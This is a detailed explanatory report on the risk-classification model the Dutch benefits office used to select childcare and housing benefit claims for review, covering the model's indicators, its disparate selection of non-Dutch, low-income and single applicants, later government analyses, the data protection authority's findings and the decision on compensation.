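# The risk-classification algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal and its follow-up in parliament

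## The benefits scandal and how the risk model worked

In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal (*toeslagenaffaire*), the state wrongly stopped paying childcare benefit to tens of thousands of parents or demanded it back, mostly during the 2010s. Childcare benefit covers part of what parents pay a nursery, after-school club or childminder, and families on low incomes receive the most. The benefits office (Toeslagen), then part of the Dutch Tax Administration, paid it in advance based on what parents reported and set the final amount after the year ended.

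Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. Until October 2019, the benefits office applied the law so strictly that one missing document or a small shortfall in the parent's contribution could invalidate the whole claim. The office then stopped the benefit, reclaimed what it had already paid, or did both. In an outline of the scandal, the University of Antwerp traces this strictness to article 26 of the act on income-related schemes. The highest administrative court repeatedly agreed that this article left no room for proportionality. The university puts the average reclaim at €27,500 to €30,000.

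Political pressure to be strict had grown after the press reported the "Bulgarian fraud", in which people collected Dutch benefits while living in other EU countries. From 2013 to 2019, CAF investigations into suspected organised fraud usually covered all the parents who used a particular childcare provider. A parliamentary inquiry published "Unprecedented Injustice" in December 2020, and Mark Rutte's cabinet resigned in January 2021.

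By 31 December 2025, the government had recognised 43,753 of the 69,577 parents who applied as victims, according to the finance ministry's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). Each recognised victim is entitled to at least €30,000. The news site NL Times, in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal* (2026), cites a report by the newspaper NRC that at least 20,000 compensated parents were not really victims. State secretary Sandra Palmen rejected this on 3 July 2026. She wrote that the old mailing records show that a standard letter went out, but not whether or how the parent replied (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026).

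The official count covers parents whom the benefits office wronged over childcare benefit, whether or not an algorithm was involved. The risk-classification model was one of several ways a claim could reach a caseworker. The office also checked benefits above a certain yearly amount, ran themed checks (for instance, on people who had moved in together) and kept a watch list of people it distrusted. The CAF investigations did not use the model.

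### One claim, from draft decision to caseworker

Most of what the public knows about the model's design comes from two letters that state secretary Alexandra van Huffelen sent to parliament on 26 November and 8 December 2021, both published as the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021). More than seventy documents accompanied the November letter, including a 75-page data protection assessment and a 30-page work description from March 2014. Rijksoverheid's *Kamerbrief over openbaarmaking risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (2021) lists both. Van Huffelen could not promise that the set was complete, because most of the papers were working documents that nobody had filed centrally.

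When a parent who already received childcare benefit reported extra hours of care, the office's payment system used the latest information to recalculate the household's total benefit for the year in a monthly draft decision. The system compared the new total with the old one and prepared a payment order. Before paying, the office loaded the month's draft decisions into the model, along with any other data the indicators required, such as the number of people registered at the parent's address.

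An indicator is a feature of the claim or the applicant. For childcare benefit, the indicators included the type of care, the distance between home and provider, income, existing benefit debts, age, number of children and whether the parent had a partner. The model scored housing benefit separately, using indicators such as the rent, the floor area, the other residents and whether the tenant had applied retroactively. It gave each claim a risk score between 0 and 1. A higher score meant a greater predicted chance that the claim contained an error, whether honest or deliberate. The average score was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2.

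Each month the office reviewed the highest-ranked claims, as many as its caseworkers could handle, rather than every claim above a fixed score. Whether a claim was reviewed therefore depended on the other claims' scores and on staffing as well as on its own contents. The Ministerie van Financiën explained in December that the office passed over high-scoring claims if nothing in them had changed, if it had recently checked them or if an objection was already under way.

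Selection delayed payments before anyone had looked at the file. The parent in this example kept receiving the old amount, but the increase had to wait until the review was over. A parent with a new claim received nothing during the review, for one month and sometimes for several, and Van Huffelen acknowledged that this could cause financial difficulty. Under the strict rule, the check often led to a large reclaim, although the office had meant it to protect parents from one by catching errors during the advance phase.

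A caseworker then reviewed the claim manually, without knowing the risk score or the reason for selection, and checked whether it met the legal conditions on working hours, the parent's own contribution and provider registration. The caseworker decided whether the parent had to send a few documents or full evidence covering a longer period. Hiding the score prevented a high number from swaying the caseworker, but it also meant that the caseworker could not tell the parent what looked odd, so the parent had to prove the claim without knowing which part was in doubt. Parents wrongly lost benefit when documents did not arrive or the office failed to record them properly.

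The benefits office, now called Dienst Toeslagen, had staff read a sample of old case files, supervised by two outside professors, and published the results as *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024). Among 600 childcare claims that the model had selected, caseworkers had written for information in 448 cases. The reply was missing or incomplete in 221 of these, and caseworkers sent a reminder in only 71. Without a reminder, the next step was to lower or stop the benefit. In a comparison group of 600 claims that the office had picked for their high amounts, caseworkers sent even fewer reminders, in 14 of 197 cases. Dienst Toeslagen found no sign that caseworkers reviewed claims more harshly after the model selected them than after other checks. The researchers drew the sample by outcome, so these numbers are not rates for all selected claims, but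 they do suggest that the office reviewed claims harshly in general.

According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the model ranked claims and caseworkers decided on entitlement. Many accounts of the scandal leave out the caseworkers. The University of Antwerp, for example, instead describes an algorithm that automatically stopped a family's benefit at the slightest mistake. The model determined who faced the strict rule. The ministry said in December 2021 that people whose claims scored highest ran a greater risk of a large correction, because the office applied the law too strictly in the review.

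### What "self-learning" meant

Staff of the benefits office built the model in 2013. They drew up a list of possible indicators, largely from experience, and supplied examples of past claims that caseworkers had judged correct or incorrect. The software calculated which indicators separated the correct claims from the incorrect ones. Only those indicators went into use, so the published lists include some that never affected anybody's score.

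The calculation also produced thresholds. If errors were more common among parents who lived far from their childcare provider, the software might set a cut-off at, say, 10 kilometres. Each indicator also had a weight, and indicators that better separated correct from incorrect claims affected the score more. The parent's own contribution often weighed heavily because caseworkers had found more errors among parents who paid a small one. Families on low incomes receive the highest benefits, so a small contribution will often have meant a low income too. Values typical of correct claims lowered the score.

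The model combined indicators rather than simply adding up their weights. The Ministerie van Financiën gave the example of the number of people registered at an address. Two residents could be a single parent and a child, which is ordinary for childcare benefit, or two adults without children, which is not. The number of residents was therefore of little use without the number of children at the address. The model made similar links between all the indicators.

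"Self-learning" meant that the office regularly added newly judged claims to the examples, after which the thresholds and weights shifted. People still chose which indicators to offer, and data analysts withdrew those that were no longer useful. The whole calculation rested on correlation, and nobody established beforehand why a feature went together with errors. The design also makes it harder to find out how the model affected a particular group, because the ministry cannot state how much any single indicator added to scores over the years. The weights could differ from month to month, and removing one indicator changed the effect of the others.

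### Where the examples came from

In 2013 some of the model's training examples were cases that staff had already checked and corrected, taken from the forerunner of FSV (Fraude Signalering Voorziening), the Tax Administration's separate register of fraud signals. FSV was never automatically connected to the model, but caseworkers still passed information between them. About half of the people the benefits office had entered in FSV were also on its watch list, and for a long time every claim or change they submitted went to manual review. The office then used the verdicts from those reviews as training examples.

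It did the same with claims that the model itself had selected. Over the years, caseworkers also judged some randomly selected claims. Neither letter gives the proportions, so it is hard to say how far the random claims balanced the others.

This arrangement could have distorted the examples, though that is an inference from the ministry's description of the training, and the letters contain no measurement of it. The office learned whether a claim was correct only if somebody checked it. Claims with low scores mostly went through unchecked, so errors among them seldom reached the examples. Within any group, such as single parents on low incomes, the claims that caseworkers did check were the ones that already looked riskiest, and a model trained on them can overrate the risk of the whole group. Random samples help against this if there are enough of them. Extra checks can also undo a false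 suspicion, provided that caseworkers keep finding the claims correct and record them as such.

Random samples could not have solved the problem of the strict rule, because the rule determined what caseworkers recorded as "incorrect". Until October 2019, a claim could count as entirely incorrect because of a small arrears. A claim could also fail because the office had mislaid the evidence. If these decisions went into the training examples unchanged, the model was predicting which claims a caseworker would reject under the strict rule rather than which parents had received too much money. Parents who struggled with official letters would then have looked like a risk, and the next selection would have included more parents like them.

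The office was late to look for such distortion. It evaluated the model's technical performance, the reviews and the financial yield, but Van Huffelen conceded in the Ministerie van Financiën letter of November that it had thought too little about the model's purpose and overall output. It first examined these at the end of 2019, for an outside advisory committee. Van Huffelen could not rule out "a certain bias". Dienst Toeslagen has since reported that it cannot reconstruct the selections, so the size of any distortion will probably remain unknown.

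### The Dutch/non-Dutch indicator

One of the indicators from 2013 was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality (yes or no). The Ministerie van Financiën gave two reasons for including it: the Bulgarian fraud was in the news while staff were building the model, and staff had the impression that applicants without Dutch nationality sometimes found the forms difficult and made more mistakes.

The deputy national ombudsman questioned the indicator that same year. After hearing the benefits office's explanation, the deputy ombudsman replied that the risk rules were not discriminatory by design but could be in effect. The indicator stayed in the model, where a "no" raised the risk score by an amount that depended on the other indicators.

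The model did not score dual nationality, contrary to a common misconception. Its nationality indicator recorded only whether a person had Dutch nationality. Somebody with Dutch and Moroccan nationality counted as a "yes", just like somebody with Dutch nationality alone. Only people without Dutch nationality, such as a parent who was both Swedish and British, counted as a "no". The model was not necessarily neutral towards Dutch citizens with a migration background, since other indicators could act as proxies, meaning seemingly neutral features that correlate with a protected characteristic.

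The nationality indicator lost influence over the years. According to the ministry, the examples came to include more and more correct claims from people without Dutch nationality, perhaps because the website explained things more clearly, sometimes in other languages. Analysts removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018. It still had a little predictive value in the housing model, and they removed it there after April 2019. Van Huffelen took the low predictive value as proof that nationality no longer helped tell correct claims from incorrect ones.

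That reading is open to doubt, because the Ministerie van Financiën explained in December that a new indicator could make an older one redundant if it carried the same predictive information. The weight for nationality could have fallen because non-Dutch applicants had stopped making more errors than Dutch applicants, or because income, household or distance had made the indicator redundant. The letters do not show which happened. In either case, analysts removed the indicator because it no longer predicted much, well before the AP, the Dutch data protection authority, ruled in July 2020 that its use had been unlawful and discriminatory.

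### The halt and the successor

The benefits office stopped running the model in November 2019 because objections and complaints were piling up and it needed the caseworkers to handle them. The management team formally ended the model in July 2020 because it did not comply with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which had applied since 25 May 2018. The office had not adequately described the privacy risks, or its measures against them, in a data protection assessment. It adopted that assessment in March 2021, sixteen months after the last selection.

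Work on a successor, the Behandelkeuzemodel ("treatment choice model"), began in 2020. The developers wrote fixed rules based on what caseworkers had seen go wrong, such as a rent that changes three times in quick succession, and did not reuse the old examples of correct and incorrect claims. The rules have no shifting weights, and the model does not learn. A claim that meets at least one rule can go to a caseworker, who knows why it was selected and tells the applicant.

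After a small pilot with housing benefit claims in September 2021, the project was renamed IGB-Huur (roughly "indication-based handling for housing benefit"). Internal notes released with the Ministerie van Financiën's *Verzenden Kamerbrief IGB-Huur* (2025) show officials struggling with the next step. IGB-Huur uses no personal characteristics, but in May 2024 they warned that apparently objective rules could still select some groups too often. They needed data from real selections to test for this, so if the test revealed a bias, people would already have lost money because of it.

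Officials considered one pilot that would only select claims and another that would also review them but leave benefits unchanged. They instead proposed the full procedure, including reclaiming benefits, with an evaluation halfway. Caseworkers would receive 372 claims a month for seven months, some chosen by the rules and some at random. The random claims would show what the rules missed, and comparing the two groups would provide data for the bias test.

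On 19 May 2025 the state secretary told parliament in a letter that this second pilot was complete and had since been evaluated, including with a human rights impact assessment (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2025). The benefits office would put IGB-Huur into regular use on 1 June 2025, for housing benefit only.

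## What the records show about who was selected

### How the records became public

In *Xenophobic Machines* (October 2021), Amnesty International accused the Dutch tax authorities of racial profiling because the model scored whether an applicant was Dutch. Amnesty worked from the AP's 2020 investigation report, government papers and parliamentary debates. Data on the people the model had selected were not yet public.

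Renske Leijten, an MP for the Socialist Party, then asked the government to publish the model, and state secretary Van Huffelen agreed. Before the documents arrived, the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws reported that the model had selected people on low incomes. Leijten raised this at question time on 23 November 2021 (Tweede Kamer, *Vragenuur*). She quoted figures sent to an outside advisory committee in December 2019, which showed that 82.3% of the highest-scoring applicants had incomes below €20,000 and nearly 90% were single. Van Huffelen replied that income was in the model partly because it determines how much housing benefit a person can get. She did not think the model had selected people for being single, but she promised to check. Whether a parent had a partner was in fact one of the model's indicators.

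The ministry released the documents three days later. They did not satisfy the House's Finance Committee, which wrote to Van Huffelen on 1 December at the suggestion of the MP Mahir Alkaya. In the letter, *Voorstel van het lid Alkaya (SP)*, signed by the clerk, Weeber (2021), the committee asked which factors the model had used, how heavily each had counted and when. The ministry could list the indicators but not their weights, and it promised an analysis of the people selected.

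### The 2022 comparison

That analysis, *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, went to parliament on 21 April 2022. The benefits office searched its payment system for every review the model had triggered and looked up what it had known about each applicant at the time. It then compared the selected group with everyone receiving the same benefit, using one monthly run from the middle of each year.

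The data for 2013, the model's first year, were too incomplete to use. For 2014, the office found the reviews but could not retrieve the indicator values from its archive, so the comparison of characteristics starts in 2015. From 2014 to 2019, caseworkers carried out about 92,000 reviews of about 79,000 people. About 66,000 of these reviews concerned housing benefit and only 26,000 childcare benefit, although the model is known mainly for its part in the childcare scandal.

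The 26,000 childcare reviews over six years average roughly 360 a month. The AP's 2020 report gave a figure of 100 a month. The published totals have no breakdown by year, so they do not explain the difference. The AP may have described a period when the office had fewer caseworkers available, but this is a guess.

For childcare benefit, the selected group differed from other recipients in almost everything except the number of children:

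| Childcare benefit, 2015–2019 | Selected group | All recipients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Without Dutch nationality | 21% | 4% |
| With a partner | 23% | 86% |
| Applicant's average yearly income | €14,948 | €38,485 |
| Average number of children | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Monthly working hours needed to justify the care claimed | 147 | 57 |
| Average distance from home to provider | 1.4 km | 0.8 km |

In the first row, non-Dutch people made up 21% of those selected and 4% of all recipients, a ratio of 5.25. For Dutch people, the shares were 79% and 96%, a ratio of 0.82. Dividing 5.25 by 0.82 gives 6.4, so the model was about 6.4 times as likely to select a non-Dutch recipient as a Dutch one. Because the percentages are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from about 5.5 to 7.5. For housing benefit, where 31% of the selected group and 7% of all recipients were non-Dutch, it is about 6. Most of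 the 79,000 people selected were still Dutch, and around 20,000 were not.

The ratio of 6.4 does not measure the effect of the Dutch/non-Dutch indicator alone. A single parent on €15,000 a year who claimed many hours of care would probably have scored high regardless of nationality. If non-Dutch recipients were more often in that position, a model with no information on nationality would also have selected them more often. The model was also meant to select new claims and changes, while the comparison group was everyone receiving the benefit. People who have just arrived in the country can only file new claims, so part of the gap may come from who had a claim pending.

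Isolating the effect of the nationality indicator would require scoring the same claims twice, once with "yes" for Dutch nationality and once with "no". This is no longer possible because the inputs, the model and the results of its runs are missing, as the Ministerie van Financiën's *Openstaande toezeggingen n.a.v. plenair debat PEFD op 15/01* (2025) confirms.

The benefits office concluded that, because the selected group stood out on so many indicators, a selected person who had differed on one of them would probably still have ended up in the highest risk group. That may be true of many people, but group averages cannot establish it for any particular person. Someone just above the monthly cut-off could have been selected because of a small addition to their score.

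The office also gave a demographic explanation, saying that people on low incomes receive the highest benefits and so risk the largest reclaims. This would fit a model that ranked claims by the money at stake, but the ministry described the score as the chance of an error.

The indicators for housing benefit concerned both how people filled in the form and their household circumstances. Among selected claims, 42% had a rent divisible by ten, compared with 6% of all claims, presumably because a round figure suggested that the tenant had not copied it from the contract. Selected households also had an average income of €8,971, compared with €16,036 for all recipients, and an average of 5.2 registered adults, compared with 1.7.

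### After the nationality indicator was gone

The figures Leijten quoted came from a table the office drew up in November 2019. It covers the 1,000 highest childcare scores in an arbitrary month of that year. Analysts had already removed the Dutch/non-Dutch indicator from the childcare model in October 2018.

| Childcare benefit, one month in 2019 | 1,000 highest scores | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
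| Without Dutch nationality | 21.2% | 4.5% |
| Family income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| At least three children in care | 12.0% | 6.2% |
| At least 200 hours of day care | 34.7% | 1.2% |
| More than 10 km from the provider | 3.8% | 0.9% |
| Living in one of the four largest cities | 30.8% | 12.5% |

After the indicator was removed, non-Dutch applicants remained almost as over-represented as in the multi-year figures. The indicator may still have done harm in earlier years, when it carried more weight.

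The last row shows how such a disparity can arise. According to the *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, the model had no indicator for where people lived. Residents of Amsterdam, Rotterdam, The Hague and Utrecht were still heavily over-represented because features it did score are more common there.

The indicator "age of citizen service number" was much more closely related to nationality than income or household type were. It measured the time since the government had activated the personal number that residents use for taxes, benefits and health care. People who grew up in the Netherlands have usually had theirs for decades, while people who moved there as adults have newer ones. According to the office's data protection assessment, the indicator's purpose was to determine how long a person had been in the country. For childcare benefit, the median age of the number was 2 years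 among selected people and 28 years among all recipients. For housing benefit, the medians were 2 and 22 years.

The indicator was therefore a fairly direct proxy. Van Huffelen's 2021 letters did not discuss it. Her successor, Aukje de Vries, told parliament in the April 2022 letter from the Ministerie van Financiën that it could be linked to nationality, and had informed the AP the day before. In 2024, Dienst Toeslagen wrote that the indicator had had a discriminatory effect. If it was still in the childcare model in 2019, it could account for some of the disparity in the table above.

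It also affected people whom the nationality indicator did not. Half of the selected childcare applicants had a number at most two years old, but only 21% lacked Dutch nationality. If both figures describe the same group, at least 29% were Dutch citizens with a recent number. Some may have grown up abroad, but the share is so large that the recorded activation dates may not always have measured time in the country. The analysis does not discuss this possibility.

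### What a two-thirds correction rate proves

In October 2022 the ministry hired the accountancy firm PwC to find out where else the risk scores had gone. The Ministerie van Financiën summarised PwC's report for parliament in June 2023. According to the office's own count, which PwC repeated in the report, caseworkers had lowered the benefit in over two thirds of the manually reviewed cases and raised it in nearly 6,000.

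In January 2024, *Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* gave fuller figures. It put the share of reductions, including complete stops, at 66%. Of the 26,054 childcare reviews, 39% ended with the benefit stopped, 24% with it lowered, 7% with it raised and 30% with no change. The median childcare review cost the applicant €1,526 a year, but one in ten cost more than €14,000. For housing benefit, the median loss was €205.

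The two-thirds figure alone does not show how well the model selected claims. That would require a comparison with a random group of claims that caseworkers had reviewed in the same way. If they had also cut 60% of those, the selection would have added very little, but if they had cut only 10%, the model would have been good at finding claims that failed the check. The model's average score of 0.05 cannot replace that comparison, because it is the model's own prediction. Caseworkers did also review random claims, but neither the 2022 analysis nor the 2024 figures include the results. The 2022 analysis only recommends random samples for future models.

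A cut also did not prove that the applicant had made an error. Some cuts were surely right. The ministry gave the example of a tenant whose home did not qualify for housing benefit. But caseworkers were applying the strict rule, and many decisions depended on paperwork. In 6,699 of the 10,181 childcare stops, the caseworker had asked for information and then stopped the benefit without sending a reminder. Some of those parents had replied, so the caseworker did not have to send one. Dienst Toeslagen has since explained that the law required a reminder for the others before their benefit was stopped.

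Later corrections are consistent with this. The final childcare award averaged €1,021 more than the amount the caseworker had left in place, although ordinary changes during the year may explain part of the difference. In the 2024 sample of old case files, 67 of the 600 childcare applicants the model had selected had objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of those 67 succeeded.

The finding that people selected by the model were treated no more harshly than people selected for other checks comes from the same sample of 2,400 files. The comparison is limited because both comparison groups consisted of claims that the office already regarded as high-risk. The housing benefit group was also unsuitable because caseworkers had often recently checked the same people. The researchers did not assess whether any of the model's selections were justified.

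One clear difference was that caseworkers more often marked people selected by the model for "deviating treatment", which sent every later claim or change to manual review. This happened in 233 of 600 childcare files, against 186 of 600 in the comparison group. The marking seldom led to new demands for evidence. The label "intent or gross negligence" was more damaging, because parents who received it could lose the right to a personal repayment plan. It followed 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare reviews, but the sample was not used to test whether it was equally common after other checks.

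These data also suggest that most victims of the childcare scandal came to a caseworker's attention in some way other than selection by the model. From 2014 to 2019 the model selected 20,022 people for a childcare review. By January 2024 the government had recognised 4,451 of them as victims, definitively or provisionally. Even if it eventually recognised all 20,022, they would make up less than half of the 43,753 recognised parents. Data for 2013 are missing, but that year would have to be exceptional to change this conclusion. The other ways of being selected seem to have been about as harmful. Leaving aside files chosen because the applicant was a recognised victim, 146 of 500 childcare applicants selected by the model had since been recognised as victims, as had 145 of 500 in the comparison group.

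### Scores in other investigations

The CAF investigations were separate from the monthly selection. In December 2021 the ministry told parliament that the CAF investigations run by the benefits office had not used the model. De Vries withdrew that statement in April 2022, after journalists' questions led the office to check again. A screening team that assessed signals of organised fraud had added risk scores to its files and could pass them on to the staff on CAF investigations. In *Vragen van het lid Azarkan (DENK) aan de Staatssecretarissen van Financiën* (2022), the MP Farid Azarkan asked why parliament had been told otherwise, and De Vries answered that Van Huffelen had not known.

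PwC tried to count the investigations in which the risk scores had played a part. In three of the screening team's quick scans, the scores contributed to the decision to start a CAF investigation. In another investigation, of 41 people, the scores were a stated reason for starting, and 15 people lost at least one benefit. Two more, covering 130 people, began with a sample selected partly on the scores. For several of these investigations, the records give conflicting numbers of people affected. The count is probably incomplete, because the data analysts also gave out scores on request without keeping a log.

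The office also used the scores for address checks, joint projects in which several public bodies investigated homes that at least two of them considered suspicious. In ten projects, the office put forward 107 addresses at least partly because of risk scores, and for 56 the score was its only reason. Benefits changed at 11 of the 107. PwC found no sign that the office had shared scores with anyone outside it.

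The numbers are small compared with 92,000 reviews, but they matter because a score meant to flag possible mistakes had become a reason to suspect organised fraud. They also matter because these investigators could see the score, which caseworkers in ordinary reviews never saw.

### Amnesty's charges and the government's reply

Amnesty International argued that scoring nationality amounted to racial profiling, and that it revealed a belief among the designers that people of some nationalities were more likely to commit fraud. The records confirm the unequal treatment by nationality. They contain no data on ethnicity, and people with two nationalities were counted as Dutch, so the records cannot show how the model treated, for example, Dutch citizens of Moroccan descent.

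The ministry gave two reasons for the indicator in 2021, but in June 2022 De Vries told Azarkan that the reason could no longer be traced because nobody had recorded why indicators were added to the model. The reasons given in 2021 are therefore probably later reconstructions of what the designers believed.

The government has not disputed that discrimination occurred. Van Huffelen acknowledged it at question time, and in a December 2024 letter the Ministerie van Financiën noted that the previous cabinet had found institutional racism.

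The ministry has answered the charge of missing oversight by pointing out that caseworkers made every decision on entitlement. De Vries added that they received only a citizen service number and so could not distinguish between applicants on other grounds, but that can only have been true until they opened the file. Amnesty accepted that people reviewed the claims, but objected that they could not see the reasons for a score and that no outside body effectively supervised the system. The ministry's own account supports the first objection. A caseworker could correct a wrong suspicion about one parent, but nobody who saw only individual files, without the reasons for selection, could have noticed that four in five selected parents were single.

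### The decision on compensation

Amnesty had called for compensation for parents whom the model selected partly because they were not Dutch. De Vries promised in April 2022 to look into it, and in June 2023 the ministry said it would first study the manual reviews. When the ministry published the file sample in December 2024, it aimed to decide on compensation before the following summer.

In an internal note of 26 February 2025, released with the Ministerie van Financiën's *Tekenversie Stand van zakenbrief Dienst Toeslagen* (2025), officials asked state secretary Palmen for her view before working anything out. They noted that the Tax Administration already had a compensation scheme for people registered in FSV.

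The Ministerie van Financiën answered on 2 July 2025, in a few paragraphs of a general progress letter. It saw no reason for "further measures" and closed the matter. The passage does not mention compensation, although according to the list of released notes, the letter would deal with it.

The ministry gave three grounds. First, nobody can determine how much nationality contributed to a score, and people would probably have been selected anyway. Second, PwC had found no sharing outside the office and no structural use beyond the office's regular checks. Third, the file sample had shown no harsher treatment.

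The first ground counts missing government records against the people who would need those records to prove their case. The second leaves out the CAF investigations that PwC did find. The third concerns what happened after selection, but Amnesty's demand was about the selection itself.

The general scheme for the childcare scandal compensates parents wronged over childcare benefit, including those whose problems began when the model selected them. More than 70% of the model's reviews, however, concerned housing benefit.

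## The data protection authority's investigation and fine

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP) completed its report, *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, on 16 July 2020. The report also covers only childcare benefit, so it leaves out most of the model's reviews. The case began in April 2017, when an informant told the AP that the benefits office was recording the dual nationalities of Dutch applicants in Excel files. The informant also suspected that the office checked applicants with a foreign nationality more often than those who were only Dutch. The AP received a similar tip in July.

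The AP asked the Tax Administration about this. On 18 July 2017 the director-general replied that it had no data on the dual nationalities of Dutch applicants and did not use nationality to decide whom to check. Both statements were wrong. The payment system still contained dual nationalities, and since 2013 the model had scored applicants partly on whether they were Dutch.

The national ombudsman opened an inquiry into the office's risk profiles in February 2018 and dropped it that December. The AP requested the papers the Tax Administration had sent to the ombudsman and learned from them that the payment system still held dual nationalities. On 25 April 2019, AP inspectors visited the benefits office in Utrecht and saw an on-screen record listing one person as both Dutch and Turkish. That month, 21 months after the director-general's letter, the general director of the benefits office told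 the AP that the earlier statements had been incorrect and incomplete.

The AP continued to have trouble getting answers from the Tax Administration. It extended the deadline for a July 2019 request three times, then formally ordered the Tax Administration to reply in September. On 23 June 2020, three weeks before the report was due, the Tax Administration disclosed another search that included nationality, a weekly search of new claims from IP addresses in certain countries. The AP left it out of the report to avoid a delay.

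### Three uses of nationality

The AP found that the benefits office had used nationality unlawfully in three ways. Only the Dutch/non-Dutch indicator was part of the model.

The data protection authority (AP) found that the benefits office's storage of Dutch citizens' other nationalities was unlawful but not discriminatory. Dutch nationality already satisfies the nationality condition for childcare benefit, so the office had no need to know about a second one. The Dutch population register recorded these other nationalities until January 2014. The new register that replaced it did not, but the old entries stayed in the office's payment system. In May 2018 the system listed 1.4 million people with more than one nationality, and the Tax Administration could not work out how many of them were Dutch applicants for childcare benefit. By January 2020 the system listed 110,000 such people, of whom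 3,400 had applied for the benefit.

The AP obtained eight scorecards, dated March 2016 to April 2019, listing the model's indicators and their points. The Tax Administration said it had used the Dutch/non-Dutch indicator since 2013, but it had not documented the model's training before March 2016. The AP therefore established a violation from "at least" March 2016 to October 2018. On the May 2018 scorecard, one value of the indicator carried 8 points, as did "missing" and "unknown", and the other value carried −1. The report does not explain the codes or how points were converted into a risk score between 0 and 1. Nationality still affected the score five months before the office removed the indicator, but the size of the effect cannot be determined from the scorecard alone.

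From 2013, staff investigating a suspicious childcare provider requested data on the parents who used it, including their nationalities. They regarded a shared nationality, family ties or a shared neighbourhood as possible signs of organised fraud. Between 25 May 2018 and 14 February 2019, the office ran 213 such searches. Nationality was a standard field on the request form, so every search returned it, even when nobody had asked for it. The AP found no evidence that nationality data had ever helped an investigation.

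In July 2013 an official also requested a monthly list of the nationalities of everyone involved in a benefit claim, to spot sudden rises within one group. The official later deleted the searches, citing privacy rules, so the AP could not determine how long they had continued.

Two searches in 2014 went further and covered all recent applicants of a single nationality. The first began after investigators traced false deductions for charitable gifts in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. The benefits office then requested data on every Ghanaian national who had recently applied for a benefit, including 6,047 applicants for childcare benefit. The AP could not find out why a tip about at most 150 people had led to a search on all Ghanaian applicants. In its own analysis, the office found no clear link between nationality and abuse and considered location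 a likelier explanation. The second search began after two citizen service numbers from an old fraud investigation became active again. The office requested data on all 363 Bulgarian nationals who had applied for childcare benefit in the second half of 2013, classed 246 of them as risky and decided to send them a letter.

These searches could return people who had Ghanaian or Bulgarian nationality as well as Dutch, but the model treated them only as Dutch. This may be one source of the mistaken belief that the model scored dual nationality.

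The fraud searches overlapped with the model in one respect. According to a Tax Administration statement quoted in the AP's report, staff on CAF investigations sometimes looked up risk scores to see whether a tip involved many high-scoring claims. The AP published the report in July 2020, seventeen months before the ministry wrongly denied to parliament that this had happened.

### The necessity test

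Under the GDPR, a public body may use personal data for a public task only if the use is necessary for that task. To be necessary, the use must be proportionate, meaning that the harm to the people concerned is not excessive for the purpose. It must also meet the requirement of subsidiarity, meaning that the body could not reasonably achieve the purpose with less harm to them. The Dutch privacy law that applied before May 2018 had much the same requirements, so the AP assessed the whole period by the GDPR's standards.

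The AP accepted that checking claims was a public task. It also accepted that the office needed to know an applicant's nationality to determine entitlement, since an applicant must be Dutch or lawfully resident. But the indicator could not show whether somebody met that condition. It gave the same "no" to four groups:

- EU nationals registered in a Dutch municipality, who could be entitled;
- EU nationals not registered in one, who could not;
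- people from outside the EU with a valid residence permit, who could be entitled;
- people from outside the EU without one, who could not.

The AP suggested an indicator that would combine nationality with residence status. Dutch nationals, registered EU nationals and other foreigners with a valid permit would all get the same value. Because the office could have used this less intrusive indicator, the AP concluded that the existing one failed the subsidiarity requirement and was therefore unlawful.

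### The discrimination test

The GDPR also requires public bodies to process data fairly, and the AP considers discriminatory processing unfair. It used a test with four parts, all of which must be met:

1. The groups are sufficiently comparable.
2. The public body treated them differently.
3. The difference put one group at a disadvantage.
4. There was no reasonable and objective justification, either because the aim was not legitimate or because the difference was out of proportion to it.

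The AP considered applicants with and without Dutch nationality comparable because they were applying for the same benefit. The model treated them differently by raising the risk scores of those without Dutch nationality. This disadvantaged them by making a manual review more likely. The AP did not need to show that the review had cost anyone money, and its report does not analyse which applicants the model selected.

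The fourth part was decisive. The benefits office had to prove that the difference was justified, and the AP found that it had not, again because it could have used an indicator based on residence status instead. The report does not examine whether applicants without Dutch nationality really made more errors.

The AP reached the same conclusion about the fraud searches. It applied a stricter standard to the Ghanaian and Bulgarian cases, where only "very weighty reasons" could have justified singling out one nationality. It did not apply this standard to the indicator, which grouped all foreign nationalities together, although the report cites European case law requiring such reasons for any difference in treatment based on nationality. The stricter standard would not have changed the result, because the indicator had already failed the ordinary one.

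The AP did not establish racial discrimination. It reasoned that nationality alone does not reveal a person's ethnic origin, and that the office had not set out to distinguish by ethnicity and could not have foreseen such an effect. The last point is the weakest, because people without Dutch nationality are much more likely than Dutch citizens to have foreign origins. Amnesty International went further than the AP by alleging racial profiling, though both condemned the use of nationality.

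### What the AP's alternative would have changed

The AP's suggested indicator would have removed most of the direct unequal treatment, because a Ghanaian mother with a valid residence permit would have received the same value as a Dutch mother. A "no" would have meant that the applicant appeared not to meet a legal condition, which is a much better reason for a check than foreign nationality.

The AP's wording would still have left some gaps. The AP notes elsewhere in its report that Turkish nationals can have a right of residence under an agreement with the EU, and that nationals of Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland qualify on the same terms as EU nationals. The suggested indicator mentions neither group, so taken literally it would have given a "no" to some people who were entitled to the benefit. This would have been easy to fix, but mistakes in residence records would have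 been harder to deal with and would have affected only foreigners.

A more serious objection is that the alternative would have served a different purpose. The model was meant to find errors of any kind, such as too many hours of care, and most of these have nothing to do with residence. The payment system already used nationality and residence status to calculate draft awards, so the new indicator might have added little. If the office used nationality because it believed foreign applicants had trouble with the forms, residence status was no substitute, and clearer forms would have addressed the problem without scoring nationality.

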